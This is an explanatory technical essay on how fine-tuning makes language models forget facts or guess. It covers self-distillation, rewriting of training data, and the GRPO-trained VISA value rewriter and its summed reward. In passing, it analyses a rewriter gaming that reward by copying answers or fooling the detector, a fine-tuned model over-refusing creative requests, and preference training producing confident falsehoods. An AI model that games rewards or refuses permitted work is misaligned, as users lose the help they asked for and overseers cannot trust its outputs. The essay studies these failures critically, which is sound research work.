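Suppose that Italy's score for Milan is 2 points higher than Greece's, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece against Italy by 4 points for Bergadena. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, Greece also gains 2.8 points for Milan, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, Greece would gain only 0.2 points, and Milan would stay in Italy. (All these numbers are invented.)

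With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but random differences build up. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the model becomes less likely to forget the fact about $x_h$ as this ratio rises:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Forgetting therefore increases with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and decreases with the model's original confidence. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

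However, the formula makes a wrong prediction when used with the similarities in the table. If random codes have an average overlap of 0.45 with real cities, a million of them give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand blended names can't give more than 10,000, even if every overlap is 1. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the million codes, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the blended names. Perhaps much of that 0.45 is a resemblance between almost any two inputs, which wouldn't favour one country over another. The account is best read as qualitative, which is how Kaplan and colleagues describe it.

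### Two remedies

Fine-tuning can aim to teach a model the task, preserve the old facts and teach it the new ones. Freezing some of the model's parameters achieves the first two goals. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one kind of layer and trained the other.

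| Training method (Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Standard SFT without the new facts | 95.8% | – |

Training only the attention layers still taught the model to answer in the right format, and it scored 94.6% on the known facts in its training set. It kept its old facts because it learned almost no new ones. In the two larger models, training all the attention parameters wasn't restrictive enough, so the researchers had to train only one matrix in each attention layer. Freezing the other parameters suits a company that wants a new format or tone and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in its examples.

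Self-distillation aims at all three goals by using the model's earlier outputs to restrain its new ones. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format. They then save a frozen copy, the teacher, and go on training the model, now called the student, on known and new facts together. At every token of a training answer, they compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's and add the difference to the loss:

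$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

This resembles the KL penalty in PPO, but it applies to the training answers instead of answers the model writes itself.

Suppose the teacher, asked where Bergadena is, gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.05. The training answer is Greece. SFT alone would move Greece towards 1 and everything else towards 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, where Greece has 0.525, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.15. (This ignores a temperature setting, which Kaplan and colleagues use to sharpen both sets of probabilities before comparing them.) Greece is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but training stops raising its probability much sooner than SFT alone would. In the associative-memory model, this smaller change does less damage to Milan.

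By the same arithmetic, though, a chatbot that samples its answers instead of always giving the most probable one might still say Bergadena is in Italy a quarter of the time.

The researchers also tried using the original model, which had not yet learned the format, as the teacher. The student then learned new facts much more slowly and kept fewer old ones. Methods that limit changes to the parameters instead of the outputs kept only 80% to 83% of the old facts.

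Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which are closer to what developers use. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers. They report that accuracy with standard SFT fell 7.4 points from the peak, but the model had scored 82.0% before training, so the net loss was only 2.5 points. They measured factual accuracy at the end of training but answer quality after four passes, the best stopping point, so a developer who stopped there might have lost even less.

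### What self-distillation doesn't protect

Another version of self-distillation failed to preserve truthfulness. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). The teacher gets the correct answer in its prompt, and the student, which sees only the question, is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers trained three models on questions about news from after the models' original training, then tested them on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

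| Model | New facts, SFT | New facts, GCD | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after SFT | TruthfulQA after GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.8% | 38.0% | 58.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% | 38.5% | 40.2% |

TruthfulQA scores fell by 14 to 22 points with either method. Standard SFT on a tool-use task lowered the same models' scores by 0.4 to 6.5 points, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the larger drops. An older method, which trains the student on its own answers, kept the scores at about 54%, but its models learned at most about 10% of the news.

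The most likely reason GCD failed is that Zhu and colleagues continually update its teacher to follow the student, so the teacher can't hold the student to what the original model would have said. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, freeze their teacher. Zhu and colleagues did test a penalty for departing from the original model, but every setting except the weakest made the model learn much less of the news. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' result for a teacher that hasn't yet learned the format.

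A model that keeps its old facts can still lose other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three models that already followed instructions. Standard SFT lowered the models' scores by an average of 35 points on four tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and code, but hardly changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The models had learned to give short answers like those in the training data. On the instruction-following test, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model, asked for a letter to a friend, wrote a single sentence.

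A KL penalty on the training answers reduced the average loss across all five tests only from 28 points to 21. This penalty was much like Kaplan and colleagues', but used the model before fine-tuning as the teacher. Shi and colleagues reduced the loss to 2.4 points by applying the penalty to the model's own answers to general instructions. Such a penalty mainly protects behaviour in the contexts where developers apply it, and a quiz about cities covers very little of what a chatbot does.

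### Changing the training answers

Developers can also keep the training method unchanged and edit the training answers to remove whatever the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, did best.

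In Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into separate claims, such as "paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect", and writes five questions to test each factual claim. The model to be fine-tuned answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the training answer, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

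Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models by asking for 500 short biographies and checking every claim against Wikipedia.

| Model and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, standard SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

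Judging from these figures, Qwen's unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, and its supported claims fell by half. Most of this drop came from the model declining to write about obscure people. The paper also reports a "FActScore" that rises from 34 to 76, but this score counts every refusal as perfectly accurate, so the 252 refusals contribute 50 of the 76 points. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as better accuracy at equal coverage.

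The gains were smaller on a second test, which covered 500 varied people, places and things. The supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2% for Qwen and from 77.9% to 82.7% for OLMo. Qwen also began to refuse too often. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

Simply training a model on its own answers didn't help. Becker and colleagues tested this as part of an earlier method called FLAME, and the supported share for biographies fell slightly, to 34.0%. These answers contain the model's mistakes, which training can reinforce.

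*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps doubtful claims in the training answers but makes the model less confident in them. It marks the factual parts of each answer and gives each sentence a risk score, which rises if the sentence depends on a risky earlier one. During training, an extra penalty lowers the probability of risky factual tokens. The penalty applies only if the training token is the model's top choice and would still be the top choice after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk.

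Oddly, that condition means the printed formula does not penalize the claims with the least support. If a sentence has the maximum risk score, the cut would reduce its tokens' probabilities to zero, so they could never remain the top choice.

The average score over three factual tests rose only slightly, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. With other penalty weights, the Qwen3-4B average ranged from 0.4 points below standard SFT to 0.1 above, so its 0.5-point gain could easily be noise. The tests also gave the models relevant text, including five retrieved passages for each quiz question, so they mostly measure whether a model uses its sources faithfully rather than what it remembers.

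### Forgetting or guessing?

Forgetting and guessing mostly explain different errors, though researchers often present them as rival explanations. Forgetting causes wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while a habit of guessing causes wrong answers when the model never knew the answer and could have said it didn't know. Kaplan and colleagues test only facts the model knew, so they can't detect errors from guessing. Gekhman and colleagues' main test can't either, because their model always had to give an answer, and swapping one wrong guess for another doesn't change the score.

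The invented places are the best evidence for the first kind of error. The blended names and the codes gave the model equal practice at stating things it hadn't known, but only the blended names did serious harm. A willingness to guess doesn't explain why the model would lose the correct answer for Milan, because Kaplan and colleagues chose held-out facts that it had recalled reliably under many different prompts. This is true even if the model learned to guess only about names that look like cities, which could explain why the codes did less harm and why the table shows a gradual rise.

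Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the guessing account because the damage spread to unrelated questions. For example, training on the locations of places made the model worse at naming companies' founders. However, the effect was only about a third as large on kinds of question that weren't in the training set (a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for kinds that were). Interference that weakens as questions become less similar to the training questions would also produce this pattern.

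Becker and colleagues provide the best evidence for guessing. They made three versions of their training set for Qwen, with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The versions differed in the remaining answers, where the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 of 500 | 51.8% |
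| 50% | 13 of 500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 of 500 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the model saw equally many refusals in training, but only the first learned to refuse often. Its training answers followed a consistent rule of stating what the model knew and declining otherwise. The other two training sets taught the model to state things it didn't know, and it kept doing so. An explanation based on forgetting doesn't predict such a large difference in refusals. The result comes from one model and one small dataset, but it suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve very little.

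The fall in TruthfulQA scores after training on news may also come more from a change in how the model answers than from forgotten facts. MMLU covers far more facts, and its scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.1 points after the same SFT runs. The truthful answer to a TruthfulQA question is often that nothing in particular happens, and a model trained to give definite answers about the news may be less likely to choose it. Zhu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

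The two remedies should therefore complement each other, because self-distillation protects the facts a model has already learned, and rewriting the training answers makes it less likely to state facts it hasn't. Nobody seems to have measured whether self-distillation reduces guessing, or whether combining the two works better than either alone.

### Does training for values raise factual error?

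*VISA* states in its abstract that fine-tuning for values causes "severe hallucinations", but Chen and colleagues don't test this claim directly. Their consistency scores measure faithfulness to the original answer, so a rewrite scores higher if it repeats that answer's mistakes than if it corrects them.

Preference training could plausibly increase errors without adding new facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) cites evidence that people comparing answers often prefer a fluent or confident one even when it is wrong. A model trained on their choices could learn to sound confident. Similarly, if the answers that express achievement or power in a training set also tend to be more assertive, a model might learn assertiveness along with those values.

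The results so far don't show that fine-tuning generally makes models state more falsehoods. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of its training. DPO raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 30.7% to 45.7%, but this gain largely coincided with a rise in refusals from 9 to 200. On the more varied test, DPO lowered the share slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. When Arora and colleagues trained models for particular values, TruthfulQA scores rose for some and fell for others.

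*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B hallucinated more after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on biomedical instructions, even though answer quality improved. But this was training for a task, and the automated checker also gave low scores to answers that left facts out.

Value training can easily introduce new facts by accident. An argument for or against immigration usually contains statistics and the names of laws, and when a larger model writes the arguments, the smaller model trained on them may not know many of these. Any rise in errors might then come from the new facts rather than the values. To separate the two, researchers could write pairs of answers that state the same facts, all HighlyKnown to the model, and differ only in the values they express. They could train the model towards one side, then give it Kaplan and colleagues'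 test of held-out facts and some questions it should decline. If accuracy and refusals both held steady, *VISA*'s claim about hallucinations would look doubtful for value training itself.

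## How does a value rewriter trained with GRPO work?

A value rewriter revises a finished answer to express chosen values while keeping its facts. In VISA, the model that wrote the answer stays frozen, so training for values can't erase anything it has learned. During GRPO training, the rewriter writes eight versions of each answer. One model scores the values each version expresses, another compares it with the original, and training makes the better versions more likely.

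Freezing protects only the answering model. The user reads the rewriter's text, and the rewriter is a fine-tuned model too (Qwen3-4B in the main experiments), so it can still drop a warning or add a false claim. The approach therefore relies on the assumption that faithful editing is easier to learn than answering well.

### Correcting answers instead of retraining the model

The idea is older than VISA. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to correct the answers of larger ones. Three of them later worked on VISA, although its reference list omits their earlier paper. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models, and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. The corrector $\mu_\phi$ then learned to produce the revised answer $y_c$ from the question $x$ and the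 original answer $y_o$:

$$L_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi) = -E\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

This is the SFT loss with the original answer added to the prompt. A good correction copies much of the original answer, so Ji and colleagues first trained the model to copy, in a warm-up where the "corrected" answer was identical to the original.

After one round of training, the same corrector worked on 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose parameters the researchers couldn't access. The corrector with 7 billion parameters increased helpfulness by an average of 68.9% on tests of empathy and reasoning, and by 21.9% on two sets of safety questions. The first figure appears in the abstract and the second in the results section, and both match the paper's table.

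On TruthfulQA, the benefit depended on the model being corrected. The largest corrector raised the reliability of Alpaca-7B, a weak model, by 16.9%. All three sizes of corrector lowered GPT-4's reliability, by 0.2% to 1.2%. Those losses could be noise, but they are what one would expect when a weak model edits a strong one.

A later corrector, *MetaAligner* (2024), lets the user choose several objectives at once, including some that weren't in the training data. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as soon as the larger model has written it, and the larger model continues from the corrected version. If the first sentence about warfarin named the wrong danger, the larger model could then base the rest of its answer on the right one. This makes more use of the larger model's knowledge, but answers became less helpful after many rounds of correction, which Lou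 and colleagues attribute to the answers being too long.

A separate corrector also adds computation to every answer, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain one reason in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already read (the KV cache), but a different model can't use them and has to read the whole conversation again. Campbell and colleagues instead build their correctors as small adapters on the answering model. Each adapter affects only the tokens after a trigger phrase, so the stored results remain valid. A router chooses among six adapters, for faults such as profanity and social bias, or leaves a harmless answer unchanged. However, the developer needs access to the answering model's parameters, which a separate corrector like VISA's doesn't require.

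Most of these correctors revise every answer towards the same idea of "better". VISA has to revise an answer in whichever direction the user requests, so it needs a way to turn that request into a target.

### From an instruction to a target

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot wants to repair its bossy answer about the father's knee. It gives the instruction "Leave the decision to him, but stress the danger." The translator $T_\phi$ reads the question, the answer and the instruction, and predicts a value shift $\Delta v$, a list of ten numbers. The value detector $D_\psi$ scores the original answer. VISA adds the two lists and clips the result, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1:

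$$v_{\text{target}} = \text{clip}\big(D_\psi(x, y_{\text{orig}}) + T_\phi(x, y_{\text{orig}}, I),\; -1,\; 1\big)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction and $y_{\text{orig}}$ is the original answer. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for three of the ten values.

| Value | Original answer | Shift | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conformity | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
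| Security | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The rewriter then receives the question, the original answer and the target, and writes the new answer. It isn't given the instruction, so anything in the instruction that the target's ten numbers can't represent is lost. For example, "Stress the danger of bleeding" and "stress the danger of falling" could both become +1.0 on security.

Chen and colleagues train the detector and the translator to minimise their squared errors:

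$$L_{\text{det}}(\psi) = E\left[\lVert D_\psi(x,y) - v_{\text{gt}}\rVert^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{trans}}(\phi) = E\left[\lVert T_\phi(x, y_{\text{orig}}, I) - \Delta v_{\text{gt}}\rVert^2\right]$$

The labels $v_{\text{gt}}$ and $\Delta v_{\text{gt}}$ are the correct scores and shift according to the training data. Each loss sums the squared errors on the ten values, so an error of 0.5 on one value adds 0.25, while errors of 0.1 on five values add only 0.05 in total.

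A constant error in the detector would do little harm. If it always scored conformity 0.2 too high, the target and the rewrite's score would both rise by 0.2, apart from any clipping. Errors that depend on wording are more serious, because the rewriter changes the wording. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate the detector is on answers it wasn't trained on. They also don't explain where the translator's training instructions came from, so it's hard to know what kinds of request the translator can handle.

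The rewriter has a long system prompt with instructions to change adjectives, the order of points and the reasons given, while keeping every key fact, step and warning. A target of +1.0 makes the value the main reason the facts matter, +0.5 calls for supportive adjectives, and 0 means no special emphasis. At −1.0, the rewriter should play the value down or reframe the passage, whereas the detector's labels reserve −1.0 for text that actively opposes the value. If the target for tradition is −1.0, an answer that merely avoids appealing to tradition therefore follows the prompt but should score about 0 with the detector.

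One of the prompt's own examples replaces "risky" with "bold" to express stimulation. In an answer about warfarin, that would remove a warning.

### The training data

Chen and colleagues built their dataset, VCR-45K, from Community Alignment, a collection of human preferences that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four answers to a prompt, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation of the choice.

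The answers were designed to differ in values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked one model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the figure was 60%. This avoids the problem Bhatia and colleagues found in standard preference data, where both answers in a pair usually took almost the same stance.

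To annotate VCR-45K, a language model reads the prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and the person's stated reason. It scores both answers on each of Schwartz's ten values as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Under the annotation prompt, the model must treat the reason as the truth, so if someone preferred an answer because it was safer, the model must score that answer high on security. Chen and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred these value profiles to ones made without the reasons or the comparison.

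The reasons should help most when people mention values. A reason such as "it was shorter" gives the annotating model no information about the ten scores, but the model still has to supply all of them. The reasons are also mainly about the preferred answer, although the rejected answer becomes a training example too.

Chen and colleagues then removed unreliable labels. The same preferred answer often appears in several pairs, because the person preferred it to several others. If its scores varied a lot from pair to pair, the scores probably depended on the answer it was paired with. They dropped the 15% of samples with the most variation, along with pairs whose two answers had nearly identical scores. This left 45,442 samples.

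These samples contain 7,452 different value vectors. Five levels and ten values allow nearly 10 million combinations, though many would make little sense. Most scores are positive, with self-direction averaging 0.51 and achievement 0.39. Even conformity, which Chen and colleagues single out for its significant share of negative scores, is negative in only about 7% of cases. The rewriter is therefore trained much more on promoting values than on opposing them.

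Chen and colleagues also claim that the rewriter learns from the data to change one value without disturbing the rest. Their evidence is that, on average, just over half of the non-target values stay the same within a pair. But that means around four of the other nine values typically change as well. Power stays the same most often, at 83%, perhaps because few answers involve power.

A bigger problem is that the dataset contains no actual rewrites. Chen and colleagues describe it as triplets of a source answer, a target vector and a rewritten answer, but the two answers are separate replies to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reply offers the support of their faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time. A model that learns to turn the first reply into the second learns to replace the content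 along with the values. SFT on such pairs teaches fidelity poorly, and in the paper's later tests, models trained only by SFT kept much less of the original meaning. The rewriter therefore has to learn fidelity from the reward.

### The two rewards

The first reward measures whether the rewrite expresses the target values. The detector scores the rewrite, giving a vector $v_{\text{pred}}$, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that vector and the target, plus one:

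$$R_{\text{val}} = \frac{v_{\text{pred}} \cdot v_{\text{target}}}{\lVert v_{\text{pred}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{target}}\rVert} + 1$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the reward runs from 0 to 2. The reward depends on the proportions between the values, not their overall strength.

In the table above, the target is 0.5 for self-direction, 0 for conformity and 1 for security. If the other seven values are zero, the original answer has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with this target, so an exact copy would receive a value reward of 1.18. A rewrite that scored 0.5 for self-direction, 0 for conformity and 0.5 for security would have a similarity of 0.95 and receive 1.95.

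The second reward, $R_{\text{cons}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the rewrite kept the meaning of the original. Chen and colleagues compute it with a textual entailment model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. They test each rewrite against the original in both directions, because each direction catches a different fault.

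Suppose the original tells the father to take paracetamol and ask his doctor about blood tests. One rewrite keeps both points and adds that gentle exercise will help. The score should be low when the original is the premise and the rewrite is the hypothesis, because the original doesn't support the claim about exercise. The score should be high when the two are swapped, because the rewrite contains everything in the original.

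Another rewrite leaves out the blood tests. Everything in it comes from the original, so it should pass the first test. But it no longer supports everything in the original, so it should score low on the second. A rewrite that replaced paracetamol with aspirin should fail both tests.

The paper has no formula for combining the two scores. In its results tables, the combined score equals two-thirds of the "forward" score plus one-third of the "backward" score. For example, forward and backward scores of 0.8523 and 0.8172 give a combined score of 0.8406. The paper also defines the directions inconsistently: forward apparently runs from the original to the rewrite in the main text, but from the rewrite to the original in the appendix. If the reward used the same weights as the tables, it penalized one kind of fault twice as heavily as the other, but readers can't tell whether that fault was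 adding content or leaving it out.

The total reward is the sum of the two, $R_{\text{val}} + R_{\text{cons}}$, so it runs from 0 to 3.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A total reward of 2.4 might be excellent for an answer that is hard to rewrite and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and encourages answers that score above that prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

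Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. The method comes from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a model to solve mathematics problems. (Chen and colleagues cite a paper about a different method, KTO.) The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

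$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The next table applies this to four invented rewrites of the bossy answer.

| Rewrite | Value reward | Consistency reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a choice, keeps the facts | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | +1.34 |
| Hints at a choice, keeps the facts | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | +0.45 |
| Still rather bossy, keeps the facts | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.45 |
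| Offers a choice, drops the paracetamol | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | −1.34 |

The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the first rewrite's advantage is 0.3 divided by 0.224, or 1.34. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when calculating the standard deviation, which would make the advantage 1.16.) The last rewrite expresses the values as well as the first, but it scores lowest because it lost content.

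Every token in a rewrite gets the same advantage, so training on the last rewrite discourages even the words that offered the father a choice, though they weren't the problem. Over many groups, such errors should mostly cancel, because the same kind of wording also appears in rewrites that did well.

The model's parameters then change to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = E\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

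Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rewrite $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the new model gives token $t$ divided by the probability given by the model that wrote the rewrite. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is +1.34, raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the token's term to 1.61. Raising the probability further doesn't increase the term, because the clip caps the ratio at 1.2. For a rewrite with a negative advantage, lowering the ratio below 0.8 doesn't increase the term either.

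Dividing by the number of tokens spreads a rewrite's advantage over its length. As a side effect, training discourages each token of a bad rewrite half as strongly when the rewrite is twice as long.

The last term is the KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, but GRPO puts it in the objective, so the advantages depend only on the rewards.

### The training recipe

Chen and colleagues train the rewriter in two stages. The first, which they call a cold start, is SFT on every parameter for two passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. Like PPO, GRPO trains the model only on its own outputs, so the model must first be able to do the task roughly.

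GRPO training follows, also for two passes, with a learning rate of 0.000002 and eight rewrites per group. If it used all 45,442 samples, the rewriter produced about 727,000 rewrites, each of which needed a detector score and two entailment tests.

The groups are much smaller than the 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*, so each group's average is a noisier baseline for judging rewrites. *DeepSeekMath* also reports its KL coefficient, 0.04. Chen and colleagues list a KL coefficient among their algorithm's inputs, but their table of settings doesn't include its value, so readers can't tell how closely training held the rewriter to its reference policy, or whether it did so at all.

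The 512-token limit on the prompt is also puzzling. The printed system prompt has about 370 words plus a good deal of formatting, so it probably exceeds the limit even without the answer to be rewritten. If so, either training used a shorter prompt or the software cut off part of this one. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to know which.

### Does every update have to improve the rewriter?

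In an appendix, Chen and colleagues argue that training improves the rewriter steadily. They rely on a result from trust-region theory, which covers updates that keep the new policy close to the old one:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{old}}) - C \cdot D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

Here, $J$ is the expected reward, $L$ estimates the new policy's reward using answers from the old one, and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any context. When the policies are identical, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the old policy's expected reward. Any update that raises the right-hand side therefore also raises the expected reward.

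The result is sound, but it applies only to updates that raise the right-hand side, and GRPO never calculates the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues point out that their rewards are bounded, which keeps $C$ finite, but $C$ could still be large. Suppose $C$ is 10, and an update raises $L$ by 0.02 with a divergence of 0.005. The right-hand side then falls by 0.03, so the result doesn't guarantee that the rewriter won't get worse.

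They also describe clipping as a "proxy" for a limit on the divergence. In their printed algorithm, each group of rewrites produces a single update. The new and old models are identical when that update is computed, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. Only the learning rate and any KL penalty then limit the update.

Even with several updates per group, clipping would affect only the tokens that the model wrote. For example, if the old model gives "may" a probability of 0.9 at some point in an answer, and "could" and "must" 0.05 each, there is a 43% chance that all eight rewrites use "may". An update could then leave "may" at 0.9, cut "could" to 0.0001 and nearly double "must" to 0.0999. The ratio for "may" would still be 1, so clipping would not limit the change, but the divergence at that point would be 0.28. Clipping also doesn't pull a token back once its ratio has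 passed the limit; it only stops rewarding further movement.

GRPO also doesn't follow the gradient of the expected reward, which is what the theorem is about. The gradient formula in the appendix subtracts the group's average from each reward, which is harmless because with eight rewrites it only shrinks the expected gradient by an eighth. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and the formula leaves that step out. If the four rewrites in the table had earned 2.503, 2.501, 2.499 and 2.497, their advantages would have been the same. Training would push just as hard on differences of 0.002, which are probably noise, as on differences of 0.2. An update could therefore gain a little reward on many prompts where the rewrites are almost equally good, lose a lot on a few where they aren't, and lower the average reward.

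Without Chen and colleagues' training, the base model, Qwen3-4B, scored only 0.23 on their measure of consistency, so most of the rewriter's fidelity must have come from moving away from the base model. It is therefore odd that they describe the updates as keeping the rewriter in a region of high consistency defined by that model.

GRPO is still a reasonable choice. It often raises rewards in practice, and the rewriter scored much better than the model it started from. A plot of the average reward on held-out prompts during training would be better evidence of steady improvement than the theorem, but Chen and colleagues don't provide one.

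## What can a summed reward teach, and what can it miss?

VISA's reward can teach a rewriter to move an answer towards chosen values while keeping most of its content. It can't teach how strongly to express those values, and when the requested change is small, copying the original answer can score higher than making the change. Chen and colleagues write that the reward serves its two aims "without explicit conflict", but they call these aims "conflicting" in the rewriter's system prompt.

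### The case for adding

The sum is simple and gives partial credit. A rewrite that keeps the facts but barely changes the values scores higher than one that fails at both. This matters early in GRPO training, when a rewriter that has just finished SFT often loses content. If the reward were zero unless both scores were high, all eight rewrites might get zero, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

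Both scores are also bounded, so a rewrite that fools the detector can gain at most 2 points. Nobody has to label anything during training. Labeling the roughly 727,000 rewrites by hand, at one minute each, would take about 12,000 hours.

However, adding the scores also gives them equal weight, so a rise of 0.1 in cosine similarity increases the reward as much as a rise of 0.1 in consistency. Chen and colleagues don't justify this weighting or report trying another.

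### When copying pays

Suppose the original answer scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three values, the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the other seven values are zero throughout. The table compares three possible rewrites. All the scores are invented, and the rewards are calculated from them.

| Rewrite | Score on third value | Value reward | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 2.82 |
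| Light edit | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.95 | 2.91 |
| Full edit | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.80 |

The full edit does exactly what the user asked, but it gets a lower reward than copying the original unchanged. In general, a copy gets a reward of 2 plus the cosine similarity between the original values and the target, while a rewrite that matches the target gets 2 plus its consistency. The copy therefore gets a higher reward whenever the rewrite's consistency is lower than that similarity.

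The copy is harder to beat when the original already matches more of the target values. If the target has five equal values and the original is missing one, their similarity is 0.89, so a rewrite that matches all five values would need a consistency above 0.89 to beat the copy. VISA's rewriter averaged 0.87 in the paper's main test.

The summed reward gives copying too much credit when the requested change is small, but it penalizes lost content too little when the change is large. The bossy answer about the father's knee had a similarity of only 0.18 with its target, so a copy would earn 2.18. A rewrite that hit the target but dropped the paracetamol, with a consistency of 0.3, would earn more, at 2.30.

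Requests for small value shifts are probably common. Most value scores in VISA's training data are positive, so two value vectors will often point in roughly the same direction. Chen and colleagues also report that about 45% of the shifts are 0.5, which is one step on the five-point scale.

The light edit gets the highest reward in this example, so training won't necessarily teach the rewriter to copy. The outcome depends on whether the rewriter can find small changes of wording that shift the values without much loss of consistency. Chen and colleagues could easily have tested this by calculating the reward for unchanged copies of their test answers, but they don't report doing so.

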